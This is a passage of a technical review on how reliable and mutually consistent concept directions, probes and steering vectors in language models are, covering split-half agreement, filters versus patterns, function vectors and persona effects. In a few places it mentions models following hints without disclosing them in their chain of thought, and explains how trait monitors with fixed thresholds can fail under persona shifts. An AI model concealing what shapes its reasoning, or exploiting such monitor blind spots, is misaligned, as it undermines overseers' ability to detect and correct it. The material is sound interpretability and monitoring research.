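The most detailed study of split-half agreement for concept directions is *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026). Its trait is sentiment, represented by pairs of messages on the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. Native speakers of each language wrote four pairs on each of 25 topics. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and AfroLlama, a model for African languages.

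Said and colleagues used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. They split the fifteen at random into groups of seven and eight, keeping all four pairs on a topic together, and averaged the cosine over 100 splits. They also trained linear probes on the first ten topics and tested them on the other fifteen. The table gives the range across the four models for activations at the last token.

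| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy (chance is 0.5) | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 | 0.967–1.000 | about 1.14 |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 | 0.767–0.867 | 1.78–2.03 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 | 0.625–0.742 | 2.57–2.95 |

Every probe performed above chance, even where the directions barely agreed. In Gemma 4 E2B, for example, a probe classified 62.5% of Yoruba messages correctly, although directions from separate Yoruba topics had an average cosine of 0.101. Said and colleagues suggest that different topics may contain different clues to sentiment, each good enough for classification, but they didn't test this. Raising the agreement from 0.101 to 0.80 would take about 36 times as many topics as one half contained, or roughly 270, by the Spearman-Brown formula. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.101 runs from −0.100 to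 0.302.

The language ranking is much more certain than the individual values. Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with twenty different choices of selection and evaluation topics. English came first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer, but the Yoruba figure for Gemma 4 E2B ranged from −0.117 to 0.275. When they averaged activations over all the tokens instead of taking the last one, the ranking held in 56 of 65 comparisons, and agreement in English and Hausa was lower for every model. Reliability therefore depends on the combination of trait, method and texts. It also depends on the extraction algorithm, since differences in means agreed across halves more closely than probe weights did.

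Agreement fell as the number of tokens per word (the tokenizer's "fertility") rose, but three languages are too few to establish that higher fertility caused the drop. Hausa and Yoruba also differ from English in grammar and in the amount of text used to train the models.

Split-half agreement can be high even when a direction measures the wrong property. Said and colleagues therefore built a direction for sentence length by contrasting pairs with more words than the median against pairs with fewer. They accepted a layer only if the absolute cosine between its length and sentiment directions was below 0.15. Without this rule, their procedure would have chosen layer 2 of AfroLlama for Yoruba with averaged tokens, where split-half agreement was 0.943. The absolute cosine there was 0.997, so the direction meant to measure sentiment mainly measured sentence length. No layer met the limit in that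 case, and Said and colleagues reported no result. Moving the limit between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any was, in 8 of 24 combinations of model, language and token method.

Said and colleagues also compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba writing with directions from three kinds of translated text. Across fifteen combinations, the median cosine with the native-writing direction was 0.338 for human translations of the English messages, 0.398 for machine translations of the English messages, and 0.756 for native messages translated into English and back.

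These medians can't be used to rank the translations by quality. Human translations had the lowest split-half agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations, so their ceiling was usually lower too. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B at the last token, the cosine with native writing was 0.464 for human translation and 0.524 for machine translation, but the ceilings were 0.641 and 0.772. Dividing by the ceilings gives 0.72 and 0.68, which reverses the order. This correction isn't useful when the directions are very unreliable. In the same model, native and human-translated Yoruba had a cosine of 0.058 and a ceiling of 0.082, which gives a ratio of 0.71, but both numbers are too close to zero for the ratio to mean much.

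All fifteen cosines for the texts translated into English and back were above their ceilings. In Gemma 4 E4B, for example, the Hausa cosine at the last token was 0.926, against a ceiling of 0.856. These texts were made from the native messages, so the two directions shared much of their sampling error, as in Varshney's compressed models. Said and colleagues warn that the ceiling is neither a strict upper bound nor a test of equivalence, and that its assumptions may not hold for these activations. A cosine near the ceiling is consistent with perfect agreement between two methods but doesn't prove it.

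### Agreement among individual examples

An averaged direction can be reliable even if the examples behind it point in very different directions. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined how this affects steering. Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 in a week. For each question, Braun recorded activations with the answer that shows the behaviour and with the answer that doesn't, and subtracted one from the other. The steering vector was the average of 250 such differences.

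Steering had larger effects and moved the model away from the intended answer less often on datasets where the individual differences aligned more closely with their average. It moved the model the wrong way on about a third of test questions overall, and on between 3% and 50% of them in individual datasets.

The lengths of the vectors show the same pattern, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, these ratios would imply that the average cosine between two individual differences was about 1/2² = 0.25 in the easiest datasets and at most 1/4² ≈ 0.06 in the hardest.

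With k = 250, the general Spearman-Brown formula converts these to agreements of about 0.99 and 0.94 between vectors from separate sets of 250 questions. Reliability can therefore be near-perfect even at a ratio of four, where steering often fails. The split-half figure alone would not reveal this, so the agreement among individual differences is worth reporting too.

Braun also measured how quickly the vectors converged as the number of questions grew. For most datasets, a vector from 100 questions had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500, and one from 150 had a cosine above 0.95. The easier a behaviour was to steer, the faster its vector converged. But the smaller samples came from the same 500 questions as the reference, which raises the cosine. Even if the differences were pure noise, a vector from 150 of them would have a cosine of about √(150/500) ≈ 0.55 with the average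 of all 500. After correcting for this overlap, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.86 between vectors from two separate samples of 150. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors from only 5 to 30 examples varied too widely for them to compare different kinds of prompt.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets. The average cosine between individual differences and the steering vector correlated with the strength of steering at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio correlated with it about as strongly, at 0.69 to 0.82. This ratio is the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. If the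 groups vary independently, multiplying the ratio by the number of examples in each group gives approximately the signal energy divided by the noise energy of the full-sample direction, so the signal-to-noise ratio also determines reliability.

Bhattarai and Alhanai then made artificial activations with a known true direction. The higher the signal-to-noise ratio, the more closely the extracted direction tended to match the true one (rank correlation 0.91). The other features in these data were random noise, but in a real model some, such as sentence length, may differ consistently between the two groups.

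## Agreement between extraction methods

Researchers who know the reliability of two directions can compare the cosine between them with its attenuation ceiling. The cosine can fall below this ceiling even when both methods capture the same trait, because some extraction algorithms compute different mathematical quantities. Their results would differ even with unlimited examples of one perfectly defined trait.

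### What each algorithm optimizes

The difference in means, v, is a convenient reference because it requires only two averages. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that it is also the solution to an optimization problem. Let h_i be the activation for text i, and let t_i be 1 if the text has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The difference in means is the vector that best predicts the activations from the labels:

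minimize over v and b: the sum of |h_i − t_i v − b|²

where b is a constant vector.

Principal component analysis works on pairs, such as a sycophantic and a candid answer to the same question. Let d_i be the activation for the first answer in pair i minus the activation for the second, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. The principal component is the unit vector q along which the differences vary most:

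maximize over q: the average of (qᵀ(d_i − d̄))², with |q| = 1

The average d̄ is the difference in means, so centring the differences removes it. Suppose the d_i average (2, 0), with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second, and no correlation between them. With centring, the algorithm returns the second axis, because 3 is larger than 1, and that axis is perpendicular to the difference in means. Without centring, the average squares are 2² + 1 = 5 and 3, so it returns the first axis, which is parallel to the difference in means. Reversing a random half of the pairs before centring also gives the first axis, because the differences then average about zero and centring removes almost nothing. Two studies that both use principal components may therefore have computed very different vectors.

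A principal component also keeps only the largest source of variation, so it misses the trait if length or formatting varies more. The difference in means keeps every consistent difference, including irrelevant ones. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) described this trade-off and tested it on directions meant to capture whether a program is correct. They tried 576 combinations of algorithm, prompt wording, token position, data and model. Overall, the difference in means picked the correct program from four candidates more accurately on both benchmarks. But when the directions came from the same benchmark as the test, the choice of algorithm explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on one benchmark and 3% on the other.

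The results also depend on how the examples are paired. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) compared 16 extraction methods in image networks, in some cases using randomly paired photographs of faces. Two random faces differ in far more than whether one of them is smiling. With these pairs, the principal component of the differences had an average AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance, compared with 0.83 for the difference in means.

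A logistic probe predicts the label from the activation, which reverses the problem that the difference in means solves. The probability it assigns to the trait is

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀh_i + b)))

where b is now a single number, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b to

minimize: −(average of t_i log p_i + (1 − t_i) log(1 − p_i)) + (α/2)|w|²

The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part penalizes long weight vectors, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

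An optimized steering vector requires no comparison of activations. The researcher writes a target text that shows the trait, and gradient descent searches for the vector u that makes the model most likely to produce it:

maximize over u: the average of log P(target text | prompt, with u added to the activations)

usually with a limit on the length of u. The result depends on how the later layers respond to u, even if no ordinary text would ever move the activations that way.

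A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its two steps are

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and c is a vector of constants. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. It uses general text and no trait labels. The labels come in afterwards, when the researcher looks for features that are active on texts with the trait. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, rank features by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, and use the columns of D for the best ones as directions.

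### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2013) describes a problem from brain research that also affects probes. If one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat, subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Both weights are equally large although the second sensor picks up none of the brain signal, so a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

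Haufe and colleagues use "filter" for the weights that extract a signal and "pattern" for the vector that shows how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. Here the pattern is (1, 0). A linear probe is a filter, and a difference in means is a pattern.

The relationship between them follows from what a good filter must do. Suppose the average activations with and without the trait differ by v, and the activations within each group have covariance Σ. Weights w then produce scores whose averages differ by wᵀv and whose variance within each group is wᵀΣw. The best weights maximize

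(wᵀv)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of v, so w points along Σ⁻¹v. The filter and the pattern have the same direction only if multiplying by Σ doesn't rotate v.

Take v = (1, 0) and

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, but its noise is strongly correlated with the noise in the first. The inverse of Σ is a multiple of [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]], so the ideal classifier points along w = (1, −0.9). Its cosine with the difference in means is 1/√(1 + 0.81) ≈ 0.74, even without sampling error.

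The classifier uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first, as in the heartbeat example. This reduces the variance of the scores within each group from 1 to 0.19, while the group averages stay 1 apart. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.76 for the difference in means and 0.95 for the classifier. The two methods still disagree when compared by score correlations instead of cosines, because their scores correlate at only 0.44 within each group.

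Multiplying the weights by Σ recovers the pattern:

Σw = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

The vector Σw points exactly along the difference in means, v. It is easy to compute even with thousands of coordinates, because each of its entries is the covariance of one coordinate with the probe's score. The covariance over all the texts gives the same direction as the covariance within each group, because the difference between the groups only adds a multiple of v.

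The cosine can be much lower than 0.74, even when the noise is uncorrelated. If v = (1, 10) and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 100, the ideal filter is (1, 0.1) and the cosine is 0.20. In general, if the largest variance along any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.20 for κ = 100. It can't be zero or negative, because vᵀΣ⁻¹v is always positive. Unequal variances can therefore explain a small positive cosine between a probe and a difference in means from the same data, but a clearly negative one would suggest sampling error or a mistake.

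The penalty on the weights also affects the cosine. For a classifier fitted by least squares, the penalty replaces Σ⁻¹v with (Σ + αI)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix. In the example with correlated noise, α = 1 gives the direction (2, −0.9), which has a cosine of 0.91 with the difference in means, and α = 10 gives a cosine of 0.997. Two researchers with identical data could report very different agreement between a probe and a difference in means because they chose different penalties.

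Pahde and colleagues compared filters and patterns for known concepts in neural networks. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They measured the true direction from the change in activations between paired images with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter (the classifier's weights) was, but the filter separated the images better. The comparison is somewhat biased towards patterns, because the true direction measured this way is itself a pattern. But it confirms that the vector that best detects a concept can poorly describe how activations change when the concept is present.

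The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders. A row of the encoder matrix E detects a feature, so it works like a filter. The matching column of the decoder matrix D is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, so it works like a pattern. The column is the one to compare with a difference in means.

### Probe weights in 150 probes

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the gap between filters and patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied the activation at each token of a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run produced the correct answer and "failed" otherwise.

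They then trained 150 logistic probes to tell the two kinds of activation apart, one for each of 25 reasoning tasks at each of three layers in both models. At the middle of the three layers, the average AUROC was 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. For each probe, they also computed the pattern Σw and the difference in means from the same activations. The table gives median cosines.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
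|---|---|---|
| Pattern with difference in means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probe weights with pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Probe weights with themselves, across folds | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern with itself, across folds | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Difference in means with itself, across folds | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes' weights look almost unrelated to the differences in means, but after the weights are multiplied by the covariance, the agreement is 0.99. The probes therefore had not found some other property of the activations. This agreement isn't evidence of convergent validity, though, because both vectors come from the same activations and labels. For a least-squares classifier with a small penalty, the two must agree almost perfectly after this multiplication, whatever the labels mean. A logistic probe behaves similarly when its predictions aren't extreme.

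The rows on folds measure stability. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions into five groups, called folds, and trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fold each time. They took the cosine between the two least similar versions. Any two versions share three of their four training folds, so even averages of pure noise would have a cosine of about 0.75. If the weights behave roughly like an average over the training examples, their cosines of 0.82 and 0.84 correspond to only 0.28 and 0.36 between probes trained on entirely separate questions. The same correction lowers the cosine for the differences in means from 0.99 to 0.96. These estimates are somewhat low because they use the least similar pair, but the weights are clearly much less reliable than the differences in means.

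Noise in the weights therefore explains part of their low cosine with the pattern. Dividing 0.30 and 0.23 by their ceilings gives about 0.6 and 0.4. Both are rough upper estimates, but they suggest that the real angle between filter and pattern is smaller than the raw figures imply. More examples would help the probes most. In image networks, Zaigrajew and colleagues found that differences in means stabilized at about 300 examples of each kind, while classifiers were still improving at 500.

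### Steering vectors for faithful reasoning

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026) compared methods that differ more. Nguyen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning, so Nguyen and colleagues used four methods to build a vector that would make the model mention the hint.

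The contrastive vector is the difference in means between the model's own answers that mention the hint and those that don't, as judged by a language model. The synthetic vector is also a difference in means, but between ready-made texts that acknowledge the hint and ones that ignore it. The other two are steering vectors, one optimized toward texts that mention the particular hint and the other toward a general target in which the model decides to consider any hints in the problem. The table gives the cosines between vectors for the professor hint on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

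| | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive with synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Either difference in means with either optimized vector | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| One optimized vector with the other | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The first row compares two patterns, so the algebra of filters can't explain why the agreement varies from almost nothing to 0.80. The judged answers and the ready-made texts may differ in more than whether they mention the hint, or the variation could come from sampling error. In Gemma-3 12B, a cosine of 0.80 means that each vector's reliability must be at least 0.80² = 0.64, assuming independent errors. The other two models have no such lower bound, and without split-half agreement for each vector we can't tell how far their low cosines reflect a real difference. The comparison also used a different layer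 in each model (layer 3 in Gemma-3 4B, layer 9 in Qwen-3.5 9B and layer 15 in Gemma-3 12B).

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the four methods work about equally well, so similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. The best evidence comes from Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where all four vectors raised the share of answers that mention the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. But the cosines in the table come from GPQA, where the contrastive vector for the same hint raised that share by only 6 points, with a 90% confidence interval of about ±9. In the two smaller models, most effects were close to zero. Vectors with little effect also produce similar results, so the study doesn't firmly establish that perpendicular vectors can have the same large effect.

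Two steering vectors can have the same effect even when they are at right angles. For example, if the model becomes more likely to mention the hint as the sum of two coordinates rises, adding (1, 0) works as well as adding (0, 1). *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues for the general case. Nothing in the optimization favors the solution that resembles a difference in means, especially when it stops after at most 20 steps, as it did here.

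The optimizer also makes a low cosine likely because it follows the gradient at each step. The gradient is the change in the target's log-probability per unit of each coordinate, so it reflects what the later layers are sensitive to, whereas the difference in means reflects how activations vary between texts. Scaling up a coordinate shrinks its gradient, as it does a probe's weight, but enlarges its difference in means.

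### Which pairs count as convergence

Campbell and Fiske wanted methods with no obvious reason to share variance, and several common pairs of algorithms clearly don't meet this standard. Zaigrajew and colleagues list the difference in means, the pattern formula and FastCAV separately in their benchmark, but point out that all three are mathematically equivalent. For example, the difference in means subtracts the average of the examples without the concept, while FastCAV subtracts the average of all the examples. When the two groups are the same size, FastCAV's vector is half as long but points in the same direction. A matrix that treated these as three methods would show perfect agreement between them for any trait, even a meaningless one.

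A probe and a difference in means computed from the same examples are not equivalent, but they share confounds such as answer length. They could therefore agree closely without measuring sycophancy. Low agreement would not rule out that they measure it, because even an ideal filter and its pattern can have a cosine of 0.20 or less.

Treating the two algorithms as methods in one matrix can even reverse the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose the differences in means for sycophancy and evil are (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). The three coordinates are uncorrelated. The first, which both traits share, has a variance of 100, and the other two each have a variance of 1. The ideal probes are then (0.05, 1, 0) and (0.05, 0, 1), and the cosines between the four directions are as follows.

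| | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same trait, difference in means with probe | 0.24 |
| Different traits, both differences in means | 0.96 |
| Different traits, both probes | 0.00 |
| Different traits, difference in means with probe | 0.05 |

The differences in means fail the central comparison badly, because the two methods' agreement on the same trait (0.24) is far below the differences' overlap between traits (0.96). The probes pass it, because their overlap between traits is 0.00. Yet all four vectors come from the same data and contain no sampling error. Multiplying the probes by Σ turns them back into the differences in means, so agreement on the same trait becomes 1.00 and every overlap between traits becomes 0.96. The two traits therefore change the activations in nearly the same way, which is hard to see in a matrix that mixes the two kinds of vector.

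Real data show a similar contrast. For 39 face attributes, such as smiling or baldness, Zaigrajew and colleagues recorded each direction's highest cosine similarity with any other attribute's direction. In one network, these maximums averaged 0.82 for differences in means, 0.30 for logistic probes and 0.17 for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier. All three methods used the same images and labels, so the choice of algorithm alone can make the attributes look entangled or distinct. Low overlap between probes for different traits is therefore weak evidence that the traits are distinct in the network.

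A better comparison converts every direction to the same kind of vector and varies the examples as well as the algorithm, since changing only the algorithm is closer to a check on the calculation. A researcher could train a probe on stories, multiply its weights by the activation covariance from a common set of texts, and compare the result with a difference in means from instructions. If the cosine similarity stayed well below the attenuation ceiling, estimation noise would not explain the disagreement. One set of examples might capture something other than the trait, or the trait might not be a single thing.

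A sparse autoencoder offers more independence because it learns its dictionary without trait labels. If one of its features closely matches a difference in means, that direction also helps to reconstruct the model's activations on ordinary text. But the researcher still uses the labels to select the feature, so a confound such as text length can affect the choice. Searching a large dictionary also produces some agreement by chance. The best match among 65,536 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07 with a difference in means in a space of 3,584 dimensions, or about 0.4 if the activations effectively occupied only 100 dimensions.

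Optimizing a steering vector is the most independent of the common extraction methods, because it relies on target texts and the model's output instead of a contrast between recorded activations. A high cosine between an optimized vector and a difference-in-means vector would be strong evidence of convergence, because nothing in the calculation favours a high value. A cosine near zero is much less informative, because many different vectors may produce the target text.

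## Agreement across prompts, personas and layers

A fairer test of convergence keeps the extraction algorithm fixed and changes only the examples, so that all the vectors are of the same mathematical kind. If two directions still differ by more than sampling error can explain, either the examples differ in something besides the trait or the model represents the trait differently in the two contexts.

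Directions for the same concept can differ greatly between prompts. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness had a cosine of 0.37 between wordings, although directions from separate halves of the items agreed almost perfectly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas from descriptions, dialogues and narration. Directions for the same persona had cosines below 0.5 between different kinds of prompt. Those cosines are hard to judge without knowing how reliable each direction is and how similar the directions for different personas are within one kind of prompt.

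### Function vectors from different formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) crossed seven concepts with three prompt formats, which is close to a full multitrait-multimethod design. Each concept is a relation between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense or plural. A prompt gives a few examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the model must work out the relation and apply it to a new word. The formats were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

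The vectors came from attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. A function vector is the sum of the outputs, at the prompt's last token, of the heads that do most to make the model perform the task. To find these heads, Opiełka and colleagues scrambled the examples ("house → cold, eagle → small") so that they no longer showed a relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured

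effect of the head = P(right answer | scrambled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | scrambled prompt)

The heads with the largest average effect across concepts and formats supplied the function vector.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, so even vectors for different concepts were very similar. Vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. The matrix therefore fails the central comparison almost as badly as possible. The format effect remained when the multiple-choice prompts required a word instead of a letter as the answer.

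A function vector keeps everything that multiple-choice prompts have in common because, unlike a persona vector, it isn't a difference between two sets of activations.

| | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| Synonym | (4, 0, −1) | (0, 4, −1) |

Within a format, the cosine between the antonym and synonym vectors is 15/17 ≈ 0.88, while the cosine between the antonym vectors from the two formats is 1/17 ≈ 0.06. These values roughly match the published pattern. Yet the third number in each vector separates the concepts perfectly in both formats, and subtracting synonym from antonym gives (0, 0, 2) in both, so the two difference vectors have a cosine of 1.

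Opiełka and colleagues argue that the near-right angles rule out any linearly accessible representation of the concept that is independent of format, but the example shows that this doesn't follow from the cosines alone. A better test would compare contrasts computed within each format. One of their results suggests the formats do share something. Inserting a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended English prompts raised the average probability of the right answer by 0.23 for the most effective head. In the opposite direction, the largest increase was only 0.02.

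### Heads chosen for consistency across formats

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output depends on the concept more than on the format. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They marked a pair 1 if both prompts showed the same concept and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. The head's score is the rank correlation between the cosines and these marks. The 1,050 prompts form 550,725 pairs, of which 78,225 share a concept. Two-thirds of those cross formats, so a head that groups prompts by concept only within a format is at a disadvantage. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

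Concept vectors grouped by concept across formats, although vectors from the same type of question still had an average cosine of 0.55. The group's earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), covered antonyms, categories and translation in the Llama models. It reported average cosines of 0.8 for the same concept in different languages and 0.7 between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. The two studies used different concepts and sets of attention heads, so 0.7 and 0.55 are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that sharing a concept makes vectors somewhat more similar than sharing a question format does.

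The earlier study found no such consistency for "previous" and "next", which relate an item to its neighbours in a sequence. Consistency also depended on the number of examples in the prompt. With one example, the vectors grouped by surface features. Adding a second example produced the largest shift towards grouping by concept.

Part of the agreement comes from how the heads were selected. The selection score is highest for heads that show nearly the same pattern that the matrix tests, and the larger models have 5,120 heads to choose from. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reuses the ranking and warns that the ranking does not prove format invariance or causal use.

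Steering provides a more independent test. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed three examples of one concept with two examples of English-to-French translation, then tried to steer the model towards the first concept. Given the word "salty", the unsteered Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability from each antonym vector, in percentage points.

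| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vectors encoded the format of the prompts they came from. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French answers almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts, so they seem to contain a general signal for a foreign language. Across concepts and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt had no examples of the task, so they apparently strengthen a concept that is already present but can't introduce one.

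The two procedures chose mostly different heads, but their choices were related. No model had any head in both top fives, although random selection would usually give the same result. Among the top 100, between 6 and 39 heads were shared, about three times the number expected by chance in three of the models and nearly seven times in Qwen 2.5 72B. For a monitor that has to work on any kind of prompt, consistency across formats matters more than the largest steering effect in one format.

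### Extracting a trait under another persona

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model is in its default assistant persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 paper, extracted them again while prompting the model to adopt other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed substantially with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They corresponded to differences in how the model behaved when steered and how well probes worked. The paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from the assistant persona, where robust monitoring matters most.

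A difference in means cancels any constant effect of the persona, which makes this result less obvious than it may seem. Suppose activations in the default role average (5, 1) on unassertive answers and (6, 3) on assertive ones, so the direction is (1, 2). If a pirate persona adds (10, 0) to every activation, the averages become (15, 1) and (16, 3), and the direction is still (1, 2). The direction changes only if the persona alters the difference between the averages. If the pirate's assertive answers averaged (18, 2) instead, the direction would be (3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the original.

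The change in direction between personas could come from the answers, since an assertive pirate and an assertive teacher use different words. It could also come from how the model represents the same text under different prompts. A researcher can separate these explanations by running one fixed set of answers through the model under every persona. If the directions then agree, the difference in wording caused the change.

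A constant shift can still make a monitor with a fixed threshold fail. Along the direction (1, 2), the default averages score 7 and 12, so a threshold of 9.5 separates them. After the persona adds (10, 0), they score 17 and 22, and the monitor flags nearly everything. The cosine between the two directions is still 1 and the AUROC within the persona is unchanged, so neither statistic detects the problem.

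If the direction rotates, the AUROC falls as well. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the two averages are three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Suppose also that the true difference under a new persona has the same length but a cosine of 0.5 with the monitor's direction. If the noise is equal in all directions, the separation halves to 1.5 standard deviations and the AUROC falls to 0.86.

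*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona. Personas can be ordered by their position on this axis. Plotting agreement between trait directions against that position would show whether agreement is lost gradually or only in extreme roles.

### Method variance or a real change

Treating the persona as a method assumes that the trait should mean the same thing in every role. This is reasonable for a developer who wants one assertiveness monitor for all conversations, but a researcher studying how role-play changes a model would treat differences between roles as the result. Campbell and Fiske made a similar point about the tendency to agree with every statement, which one tester may want to remove and another may want to measure.

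At least some concept directions keep their meaning across contexts even when their scores change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear probes in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. The resulting preference vector tracked the model's choices as they shifted across a range of prompts and situations, so its scores changed because the model's preferences did.

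Truth probes are harder to interpret. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models endorsed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and the probes' readings also moved towards "true". But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%, so most of the effect did not depend on them.

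If the probe is meant to measure what the model itself represents as true, the shift could be a measurement error or a real change in that representation. If the probe measures what the current speaker would accept, it is working correctly in both contexts. The data fit either description, so the apparent method effect may come from mislabeling what the probe measures.

The other traits in a matrix can also help distinguish method variance from a real difference in a trait. If a persona adds the same component to the directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination, those directions overlap more within that persona, which is the usual sign of method variance. If the persona changes only the sycophancy direction, the change is a trait-by-method interaction and could reflect a real difference in what sycophancy means for that persona. The consistent differences in the ICML paper could fit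 the first pattern, but they could also mean only that each trait's direction changed in its own way.

### Comparing directions from different layers

The effect of a persona can depend on the layer. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. A study that used a middle layer might therefore find agreement between personas that is absent in later layers.

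When layers are treated as methods, the cosine between two layers' directions can understate their agreement. It compares the vectors coordinate by coordinate, so it is a valid measure only if each coordinate plays the same role at both layers. The residual stream gives some reason to expect this, because a vector added at layer 10 is still present at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. But the layers in between can also move information. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and these layers copy the first into the second and erase the first. If the sycophancy direction is (1, 0) at layer 10, it is (0, 1) at layer 20, and the cosine is 0 although every text has the same score at both layers.

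Correlating the projection scores avoids the problem. If w1 and w2 are the directions at the two layers, the correlation is

r = w1ᵀΣ12w2 / √(w1ᵀΣ11w1 · w2ᵀΣ22w2)

where Σ11 and Σ22 are the activation covariances at each layer. Σ12 holds the covariance of every coordinate at the first layer with every coordinate at the second. In the example, r is 1. However, neighbouring layers hold nearly the same activations for a given text, so a direction and its counterpart one layer later will have highly correlated scores whatever they measure. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum, such agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

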